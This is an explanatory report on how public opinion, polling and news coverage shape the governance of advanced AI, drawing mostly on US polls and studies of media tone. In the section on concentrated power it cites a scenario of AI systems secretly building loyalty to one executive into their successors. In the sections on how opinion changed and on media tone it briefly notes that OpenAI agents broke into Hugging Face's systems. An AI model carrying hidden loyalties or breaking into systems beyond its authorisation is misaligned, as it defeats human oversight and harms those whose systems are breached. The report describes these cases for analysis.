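# How public opinion and media incentives shape the governance of advanced AI

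## Who decides how advanced AI is governed, and where does the public come in?

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their near successors, which a small number of companies build. AI governance covers the laws, agencies, voluntary agreements and company rules that determine how those companies build, release and control the systems. Nobody has overall authority. In the United States, home to most of the leading companies, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the start of December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states legislating in the absence of such a law. Decisions therefore come from the companies themselves, the White House, Congress, state governments, town councils and foreign governments.

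### The decision-makers

Company leaders are the first to decide, often alone, which AI systems to train, which tests to run and when to release a system. Where no statute applies, outsiders can scrutinize only what the company allows. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 December that the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *What's In A Name?* (2026), such promises can still, over time, shape what people expect of a reasonable company.

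The president can instruct federal agencies by executive order. In December 2025, Trump used one to set up a task force of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws conflict with his policy (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But an order cannot rewrite a statute. When Trump told agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Arnold & Porter advised clients that the order placed no duties on private parties and that only Congress could change the legal definition. A president's informal influence goes further than these formal powers. The board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in 2026 that it did not intend to bring back a chief executive who had resigned. It reinstated him within days, after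 Trump and the vice president pressed the directors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Agencies hold narrower powers with large effects. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may go to China. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 of them, though none had shipped, according to licensing records that a House committee chair released in November 2026.

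Congress can bind everyone, including the states. Its strongest tool against them is preemption, a national rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Preemption can also be partial. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the developers of the largest models, would originally have barred new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones.

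States have meanwhile done most of the legislating. Broadband Breakfast cites an industry economist's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto.

Town and county councils have some influence over advanced AI because it runs in data centres, which need land, water and a great deal of electricity. A council can refuse a building permit or impose a moratorium (a temporary halt) on new projects, but it has no say over what companies do with the computers in a data centre.

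Abroad, the European Union has gone furthest among democracies in passing binding law. Its AI Act of 2024 requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. The British government runs the AI Security Institute, which tests new models with the companies' consent. Ministers can ask Parliament to make such tests compulsory. In China, rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can therefore keep a product off the market.

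### How the public can reach them

Elections are the least precise way for the public to influence how AI is governed, because one vote has to express a view on every issue at once. In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took six governorships from Republicans. The winners in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned on a hard line against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). It is harder to tell what those voters wanted done about AI. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin, 2026) reported that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher among voters' concerns.

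Party loyalty makes the message even less clear. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) found that a quarter of Americans who opposed a data centre in their community still planned to vote for the Republican House candidate, although Trump had championed data centres. Some people in that position change their opinion rather than their vote, following a party cue, a signal of where their party or its leader stands.

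Officials also respond to elections that have not happened yet. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but before the vote he announced that Texas would stop issuing new data-centre permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost anyway, to an opponent who called the pause "in name only". The case shows a weakness in relying on officials to anticipate how voters will react, because voters notice an announcement but few check whether the permits have stopped.

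Ballot measures let voters decide a question directly. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June 2026 by 86% to 14%, according to the planning newsletter CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). In November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that more than half had begun as citizen initiatives.

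These results are lopsided, but their reach is narrow. Many of the measures apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts of power demand, or for a limited period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A proposal to ban data centres above 25 megawatts throughout Ohio failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed three developments with a combined 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. The United States does not hold national referendums, so voters cannot use this route to decide which models a company may train.

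People can protest without an official's permission or a ballot measure, but protesting gives them no formal power over anyone. CP&DR observed that protests against data centres rarely prevail, and treated Monterey Park, where residents had a binding vote, as the exception. Protesters are better at drawing in people who do have that power. Mother Jones traces much of the national movement to Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, that challenged xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over pollution from one of its facilities.

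Customers and employees can put pressure on a company directly. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers. Pressure can also reduce outside scrutiny of a company. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, on the outside ethics board that Google announced in 2019. Campaigners objected to one conservative member's remarks about gay and transgender people, other members resigned, and Google abandoned the board within a week. Suleyman is not a neutral source, since he had spent two years setting up the board, and by his own account it had no legal power to block anything. Still, Google ended up with less outside scrutiny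 than it had offered. Boycotts are limited because the people most hostile to AI are often not customers.

Lawsuits can force a company to answer questions under oath and pay for harm. They are slow and expensive, and a settlement can end a case before any judge says what the law requires. Companies and governments can sue too. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, and the privacy group EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

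Press coverage affects all the other routes for public influence, since people cannot vote, march or sue over what they have never heard of. On 7 November 2026 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies, some with ties to blacklisted firms, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them. Within weeks, as Lau and colleagues recount, a House committee chair had published licensing records, and the department had closed one loophole and blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that the Times had also covered. The timing suggests that the coverage had an influence but does not prove it, because Commerce agents had already spent months investigating Megaspeed. That investigation had gone on out of public view, which also points to a weakness of relying on the press, since reporters depend on others for access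 to information.

Most of these examples are American, and the public does not have the same routes to influence everywhere. Europeans and Britons have versions of nearly all these routes. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out and have no independent press or courts, so their influence is limited to consumer choice and to discontent that officials choose to heed.

### Why 80% can lose to 10%

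Political scientists use the term "responsiveness" for the degree to which policy follows what the public wants. Politicians who want to be responsive, or just to stay in office, need to know which side of an issue most people take, but the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to people compared with other issues, is often more important.

Suppose a district has 1,000 voters and two candidates for Congress. Alba favours a law that would make AI companies submit to outside safety audits, and Brook opposes it. Of the voters, 800 support the law, 100 oppose it and 100 have no view. Before anyone mentions audits, Alba leads by 520 to 480. The 800 supporters choose between candidates on prices, health care and party, so the audit issue doesn't change their votes. The 100 opponents believe they will lose their jobs if the law passes, and they vote only on that issue. Sixty of them had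 planned to vote for Alba but switch to Brook, who wins by 540 to 460 despite opposing a law that 80% of voters support.

Only 21 voters would have had to switch, since each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Alba's side could have won without persuading anyone else to support the law. If 50 of the law's supporters who planned to vote for Brook had cared enough about it to vote for Alba instead, Alba would have won 510 to 490. Nobody could tell from a poll showing 80% support which of these results to expect.

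A few donors with an intense interest in AI rules can use a super PAC to make candidates fear them as much as a bloc of voters. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided that it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Candidates' fear may be misplaced. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that the committees that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories.

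Democracy has not necessarily failed when a majority loses. Masley imagines a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, that votes on each new building and never approves a mosque. He sees the same danger when opponents of data centres say that nobody asked for them, since about a quarter of Americans report using chatbots daily. He also claims that data centres burden their neighbours no more than other industries do. Many of those neighbours disagree, but his point about minorities does not depend on that claim. The public includes both people who use AI and people who fear it. Measuring responsiveness can show whether policy follows public opinion, but it does not settle whether policy should follow it.

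### Four forms of concentrated AI power

The public's ways of influencing AI governance matter most where they might keep power from becoming concentrated. AI power is concentrated when so few people control the most capable AI, or what it makes possible, that others cannot check them. This concentration takes at least four forms, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

**A few companies dominate the market.** Everyone else then has to accept their terms for using AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a company's lead in AI could compound. A company with better systems would in effect have millions of tireless workers, and could add more by buying computing power, without the delay of hiring and training people.

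**A few people control a company.** This can happen in a crowded market as easily as in a monopoly. In Hadshar's example, a chief executive has AI systems build hidden loyalty to him into their successors. If governments then buy the successors, he gains control inside ministries and armies without their knowledge.

**The executive controls the technology.** In this scenario, a president or prime minister insists on AI that obeys him personally instead of following the constitution and the law, as it should. Today a leader who wants to cancel an election needs the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, some of whom will refuse. Hadshar worries that automation would remove the people who might refuse.

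If one country leads the rest in advanced AI, power might be widely shared inside that country, but foreigners would still have no vote over it. American limits on chip sales to China help preserve such a lead, and in late 2026 lawmakers of both parties were trying to tighten them. The limits also strengthen the executive branch at home, because they let the Commerce Department decide who may buy the chips.

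The public's ability to check any of these depends on a series of steps. News coverage and daily experience shape what people think about AI and how much they care. Parties, candidates and donors respond to that concern or try to redirect it with cues and money. Officials and company leaders then make decisions partly in response to the pressure they expect, and those decisions increase or reduce the number of people who control the technology. Public debate carries information from each step to the next, as citizens, journalists and officials learn what is happening, argue about it and find out what others think. The process can also run in reverse, because whoever gains control over advanced AI gains some influence over what the public hears about it.

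## What do people think about AI, and how firmly?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want more regulation of it. Far fewer consider it one of the country's main problems, and answers to many specific questions about AI depend heavily on the wording.

### The latest polls

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an AP story in the Los Angeles Times. Other pollsters had found much the same that spring. YouGov (2026), polling for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov had found 71% three weeks earlier on a similar question, so a gap of a few points between such polls means little.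 In May, Fox News found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast.

ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked a wider set of questions from 9 to 13 October. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel, which is more reliable than a panel of volunteers, and reported a margin of error of 2 points. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. People were evenly split on its effect on themselves, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad. Only 17% called AI "extremely" bad for society, so about four in ten Americans called it bad in milder terms.

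When the same people rated particular dangers, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, but that figure is hard to interpret because "high risk" can mean that something is likely or that it would be terrible if it happened. Hopes were much lower than fears, with 20% seeing a big chance that AI would make people more productive and 13% seeing a big chance of many new jobs.

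### Worry, rules, priorities and costs

People who worry about AI may not want the government to regulate it, and those who do want regulation may not care enough to vote on it, or may stop supporting it when they learn its drawbacks. Pollsters measure these attitudes with different questions, but headline writers often treat them as the same.

Support for rules is broad. Two-thirds of ABC's respondents said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked in its two 2026 surveys whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount, and 65% and 68% chose "too little".

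None of these questions describes a specific rule, however, so a respondent who imagines a ban on fake videos gives the same answer as one who imagines a licence for training large models. In the Fox News poll, 63% also lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. Voters who want rules but expect officials to write bad ones have little reason to reward a candidate for promising them.

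Fewer people consider AI a pressing issue than support rules for it, though the size of the gap depends on how pollsters measure it. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) asked 5,062 adults about several economic worries, one at a time, from 28 September to 4 October 2026. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, about the same share as for the difficulty of finding work (48%). Far more were very concerned about petrol and energy (74%), food and consumer goods (73%), health care (69%) and housing (66%), and far fewer about the stock market (21%).

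People can say they are "very concerned" about every issue on a list. Questions that make them compare issues better indicate how they might vote, and AI ranks lower on those. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities included the economy, health care and the war with Iran.

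The hardest test of concern about AI is an open-ended question, which gives no list of issues to choose from. Gallup regularly asks Americans, in the words of its July 2026 questionnaire, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" AI can rank high only if people think of it unprompted and ahead of everything else. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that people in 107 countries most often named the economy, work, governance and safety, rather than AI, as their country's biggest problem. The format probably understates concern about AI, since a truck driver who expects a machine to replace him may answer "jobs".

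Fatalism may be one reason people want rules for AI but rank it below other issues. A truck driver from Minnesota told the AP that losing jobs to AI was his main concern, and then said of AI's course, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people understand public issues, often sees this attitude. In The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, a member of its staff writes that the public sees AI as either a path to utopia or an approaching apocalypse, and as unstoppable either way. People who believe that have little reason to make demands of politicians. But the institute wants more regulation, and its article makes this point in an argument about how to campaign, without measuring how fatalists vote.

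Pollsters have measured people's willingness to accept trade-offs least often. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed Americans for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on competition with China. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed even with fewer rules. This is better evidence than a question about regulation alone, because it includes a drawback. But slower development is easy to accept for people who already think AI is moving too fast. In this question, Gallup did not ask people to accept China gaining an advantage, which is Trump's objection to slowing down.

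The AP-NORC poll did ask about China, but in a separate question. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. These figures add up to well over 100%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have called both important. The poll doesn't show which goal those people would give up if they had to choose.

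### Has opinion changed?

Pollsters can measure a trend only by repeating a question in the same words. Pew Research Center has asked for years whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It then stopped rising, and was 50% in 2025.

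Other repeated questions show attitudes improving for a time and then getting worse. The Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. The percentage answering "good" minus the percentage answering "bad" rose by 19 points between June 2023 and July 2025, then lost the whole gain by December. The fall is too large to be due to chance in samples of about 1,000. In surveys with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes improved for two years before Americans "cooled" in 2026, especially young adults.

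The share of workers who worry that technology could make their own job obsolete rose seven points in a year, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with the Democrats, reports that demand for AI regulation has also grown (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But when a Fox News poll let voters describe their feelings about AI in their own words, fewer called themselves afraid or called AI dangerous than in 2023 (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*).

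| Repeated question | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI programs good for America, minus bad | Napolitan News Service | +1 (June 2023), +20 (July 2025) | +1 (December 2025) |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| Workers who fear technology could make their job obsolete | Gallup (Saad) | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 | Gallup (cited in The Contrarian) | 27% (2024) | 47% (2026) |
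| Say in their own words that they are afraid or that AI is dangerous | Fox News | 16% (2023) | 10% |

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, reported by BusinessWorld, 71% of respondents worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% worried that someone could use it to stir up political chaos. When Ipsos asked about these subjects again in October 2026, the share who feared that AI could get out of control had barely changed, even though a group of AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the months between. The souring of opinion in 2026 is therefore clearer in views about work and regulation than in fear of losing control of AI.

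More people have also been using AI, but they don't feel better informed about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. But in Quinnipiac University (2026) polling, 45% of people said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in March 2026, compared with 47% in April 2025. Because many people don't feel they know much about AI, their opinions may be easy to change.

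### How the question changes the answer

In April 2026 two pollsters asked Americans which party would handle AI better. Fox News (2026) found that 51% of registered voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, so nearly all of them picked a party. ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos also found the parties roughly level, but about half of their respondents trusted neither.

The polls give similar pictures of the contest between the parties but differ on how many people prefer either one. This is probably mainly because Ipsos let people choose "neither" or "both equally" as well as a party, while Fox did not. When Ipsos asked again in October, 49% chose "neither", 6% "both equally", 26% the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. Fox counted registered voters, who tend to have firmer party loyalties than other adults, but that is unlikely to explain why half the public chose "neither". Someone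 with a slight preference for the Democrats could consistently answer "Democrats" to Fox and "neither" to Ipsos.

Offering an "unsure" option can also affect how much opposition a poll finds. When Navigator Research asked about building a data centre in people's own community, 36% supported it, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure. ABC put local opposition at 72%. Leaving out Navigator's unsure respondents raises opposition to only 47%, and counting them all as opponents raises it to 64%, so the answer options explain at most part of the difference. The public had probably also made up its mind between the two polls. Most of Navigator's respondents had heard little about data centres, whereas ABC polled weeks before an election in which they were a prominent issue.

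Lists of risks also prompt people to express concerns they might not have raised themselves. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs, and 65% said decrease. When Fox asked voters to say in their own words how they felt about AI, only 5% mentioned a threat to jobs and 1% mentioned data centres. Fourteen per cent called AI innovative or helpful, and another 14% called it a bad idea.

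The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland deliberately briefs its respondents before asking about proposals. Its questionnaire mentions, for instance, that people have used AI to spread misinformation, make fake videos and steal private data. The results show what Americans might think after studying the question, but are a poor guide to what they think now, because voters don't get such a briefing before an election.

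### Who paid for the poll?

Poll sponsors can usually get favorable results without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, commissioned a Morning Consult poll soon after Trump's order against state AI laws. In the results (Tech Oversight Project, 2026), 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws "so they can address local needs and concerns", while 24% wanted to prohibit such laws "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations".

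Both answers included a reason, but one reason appealed to communities and the other to companies. The question also began with the fact that Trump had signed the order, which gave people a party cue. An industry group could have described the second option as one clear standard that protects every American equally, which would probably have won it more support. States would plausibly still have won, given how many people want more regulation, but this poll can't establish by how much.

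Sponsored and independent polls often agree on plainer questions. Navigator found that 66% wanted more regulation, which falls between Annenberg's two figures for "too little". In July 2023 YouGov polled voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, and found that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three years later AP-NORC, which is not an advocacy group, also offered "about right" as an answer, and 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow".

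Groups friendly to technology companies can also get milder results. The Foundation for American Innovation, one such think tank, found that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39% more harmful. Napolitan got a similar split in December 2025, with 41% saying good and 40% bad. By contrast, The Washington Times (2026) reported that in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the reverse. The wording may explain some of the difference, because a question about costs prompts people to think of costs, while "helpful" may remind them of times a chatbot helped them.

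Readers of a sponsored poll should look for the full wording and the results that the sponsor left out of its press release. Compilations need particular care because the compiler's choice of polls can mislead even when each poll is sound. Public Citizen, for example, campaigns for stricter AI rules and has gathered polls on the subject.

Even a poll without a sponsor can mislead if its respondents don't represent the public. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reported that most respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its rewards. The respondents were readers of The Epoch Times, a conservative newspaper, and surveying more of them would not have made the result more representative of the country.

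### Differences by age, sex and country

Young adults were once optimistic about AI, but in the United States they no longer are. In the October ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. People under 30 were also more likely than those over 65 to oppose a data centre in their community (80% to 69%).

Polls agree less about the age gap on other questions. AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about AI's speed than those over 60, but Fox found in May that voters over 65 were more likely to think AI was moving too fast, and YouGov found the same pattern as Fox. On jobs, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Generation Z was the most pessimistic, while CBS News found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Young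 people may have soured on AI over the summer, which would fit Gallup's results, or they may dislike what AI does to society without minding its speed as much.

Women are warier of AI than men are. More of them told Fox that AI was moving too fast, and 60% of women without a college degree viewed AI unfavourably in April, compared with 54% of all voters. The parties also differ, but majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation in Navigator's October poll.

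Pollsters have examined familiarity more than any other explanation. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 34% of heavy users were negative about AI, compared with 46% of non-users and 47% of light users. The foundation's poll also found more optimism among frequent users. But people who like AI use it more, so the comparison can't show that using it changes anyone's mind. Two other facts suggest that using AI doesn't simply make people like it more. Americans as a whole turned against AI while their use of it was rising, and people under 30, who report using AI more than older people do, were the most negative age group in the Annenberg survey, at 53%.

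Opinion outside the United States is often more favourable. In spring 2025 Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. A median of 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% felt both equally. The share who were mainly concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. In 2024 Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The share who agreed was 83% in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, but only 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

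These gaps are too wide to result from sampling alone, though the Asian figures probably overstate somewhat how favourably people view AI. Ipsos interviews people online, which leaves out many poorer and rural residents in countries such as Indonesia. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Low concern doesn't always mean enthusiasm, either. No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any of Pew's 25 countries, so most South Koreans must have chosen the middle answer.

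National wealth doesn't explain the pattern. Pew found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI, which might make them more anxious, but South Korea is rich and its people were the least worried of all. Trust in government might also explain it. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. But comparing countries at a single point in time can't separate the effect of trust from the effects of other differences between India and the United States, such as incomes, job markets and what people hear about AI.

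## What does the news say about AI, and what incentives shape it?

Leading newspapers in the United States and Canada are more than twice as likely to cover AI negatively as outlets in India, China and the Middle East, which may contribute to differences in opinion between countries. But in most counts of AI coverage, favourable stories outnumber unfavourable ones. Companies supply much of the material for this coverage. Coverage became more critical in the first half of 2026.

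These findings come from content analysis, in which researchers code many news items by fixed rules to measure their topics, sources or tone. The simplest measure is volume. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. There were very few until 2015. The number peaked in 2019, dipped, then surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT.

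Coverage of AI's dangers also grew. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Because the study is about stock prices, it may define risk more broadly than most people do.

### What the counts show

In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford University, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60% of the articles started from a company's product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. According to Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, the outlets often repeated companies' claims about the value of AI and treated AI as a private commercial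 matter, which left little role for public action.

That study predates ChatGPT by four years, but its findings were typical. Nielsen cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms. Framing an issue means presenting it so that one aspect guides how people judge it.

The most detailed recent comparison between regions gives a less positive picture of North American coverage. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examined 8,924 articles about AI that twelve English-language outlets published between January 2022 and September 2024, along with a sample of 4,000 comparison articles from the same search that were mainly about something else. Two language models rated each article's tone and named the lesson a reader might take from it. They rated 33.1% of the North American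 AI articles as negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other three regions. But they rated a higher share of the North American comparison articles, 40.8%, as negative.

North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, for instance about risk, privacy or accountability. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that much of the caution reflects a general tendency toward negative reporting in North America rather than a specific worry about AI.

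Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. In their printed instructions for rating tone, they ask the models how an article portrays AI, not how gloomy the article is overall. An article that portrays AI negatively will usually carry a cautionary lesson, so adjusting for tone would shrink the gap whatever its cause. It is also unclear what the models were rating in comparison articles that barely mention AI, some of which the search picked up only because they were about Air India.

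Press freedom may also explain part of the regional difference. The Chinese sample, for example, includes the state-owned China Daily. The finding that North American papers cover AI more negatively than the outlets in the other regions doesn't depend on the explanation.

Danish coverage of AI in business was mostly favourable. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, coded 498 articles from 2025. A third were about companies' strategy or market position, and only 27 were about companies that made little or no use of AI. The researchers coded tone from the headline and subheading alone, so they would have missed doubts raised only in the body of an article. Their negative category also includes stories that treat a lack of AI as the problem, such as one about the cost of "missed robot gains" in construction, so the share of articles critical of AI itself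 was probably smaller than the negative figure.

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines, also found more positive than negative ones, although most were neutral. The most recent figures come from *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), which covers 6,006 articles from 500 outlets worldwide. Sanchis, who works for CARMA, a firm that measures press coverage for companies' communications departments, found that the negative share more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026.

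| Study | Material | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | 46% | 37% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | Headlines, August 2024 to July 2025 | 18% | 5% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | Danish business coverage, 2025 | 47% | 21% |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, January to June 2026 | 47% | 28% |

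The rows don't form a single trend, because each team defined tone differently. Only the last two are meant to be compared, and even they cover different sets of countries. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes the 2025 sample as 12,000 articles from 37 markets, while the 2026 sample came from 45. The eight extra markets could explain some of the rise in negative coverage, but probably not all of it.

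Sanchis's figures end in June 2026, just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No one appears to have published a comparable count for the following months, so it is unclear whether the incidents of that summer and autumn made coverage even more negative.

### Uncritical or alarmist?

Nielsen thinks journalists too often take the industry's claims at face value. Other critics complain instead that coverage is alarmist. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes about an "AI panic" in which reporters play up the risk of human extinction. *The New York Times is grasping at straws* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, calls the Times's tone apocalyptic and accuses the paper of promoting the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but gives no count of articles to support this.

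Both sides can find examples because coverage varies so much between outlets. In the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied, benefits outweighed costs in 58% of The Wall Street Journal's AI articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 27%. At The Washington Post, the shares were 29% and 50%. In Denmark, the trade press ran about five positive articles for every negative one, while national newspapers and broadcasters were nearly balanced. A chief executive who reads the trade press and a lawmaker who reads The Washington Post could reasonably disagree about how the media treat AI.

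The tone of a story also depends on its subject. Of the Danish articles about efficiency and finances, 72% were positive, whereas those about regulation were mostly unfavourable. Piper and Pearman found that North American papers were most negative about AI in politics and generally positive about it in health care, finance and computer chips.

News coverage of AI gives human extinction much less attention than complaints about media panic imply. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), 50.9% of North American articles on AI's harms dealt with societal risks and 32.9% with legal ones, but only 6.7% with existential ones. Similarly, when The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal covered generative AI, which produces text and images, they most often discussed its effects on society and the economy, according to *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026).

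Outlets also emphasize the AI dangers that suit their politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about harm to the economy, society and the environment. Its sample excludes paywalled articles, and therefore much of the largest newspapers' work. Brennen and Nielsen found a similar split in Britain in 2018, when right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination.

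Coverage also varies by period. Just before ChatGPT, the three American newspapers in Vicsek and colleagues' study expressed disappointment with AI more often than hype, and only five of 208 articles mentioned mass job losses. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023, which found them more critical than earlier research had suggested. By early 2026, job losses had become a regular theme. Sanchis found that 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI was about layoffs, and just over half of those articles were negative.

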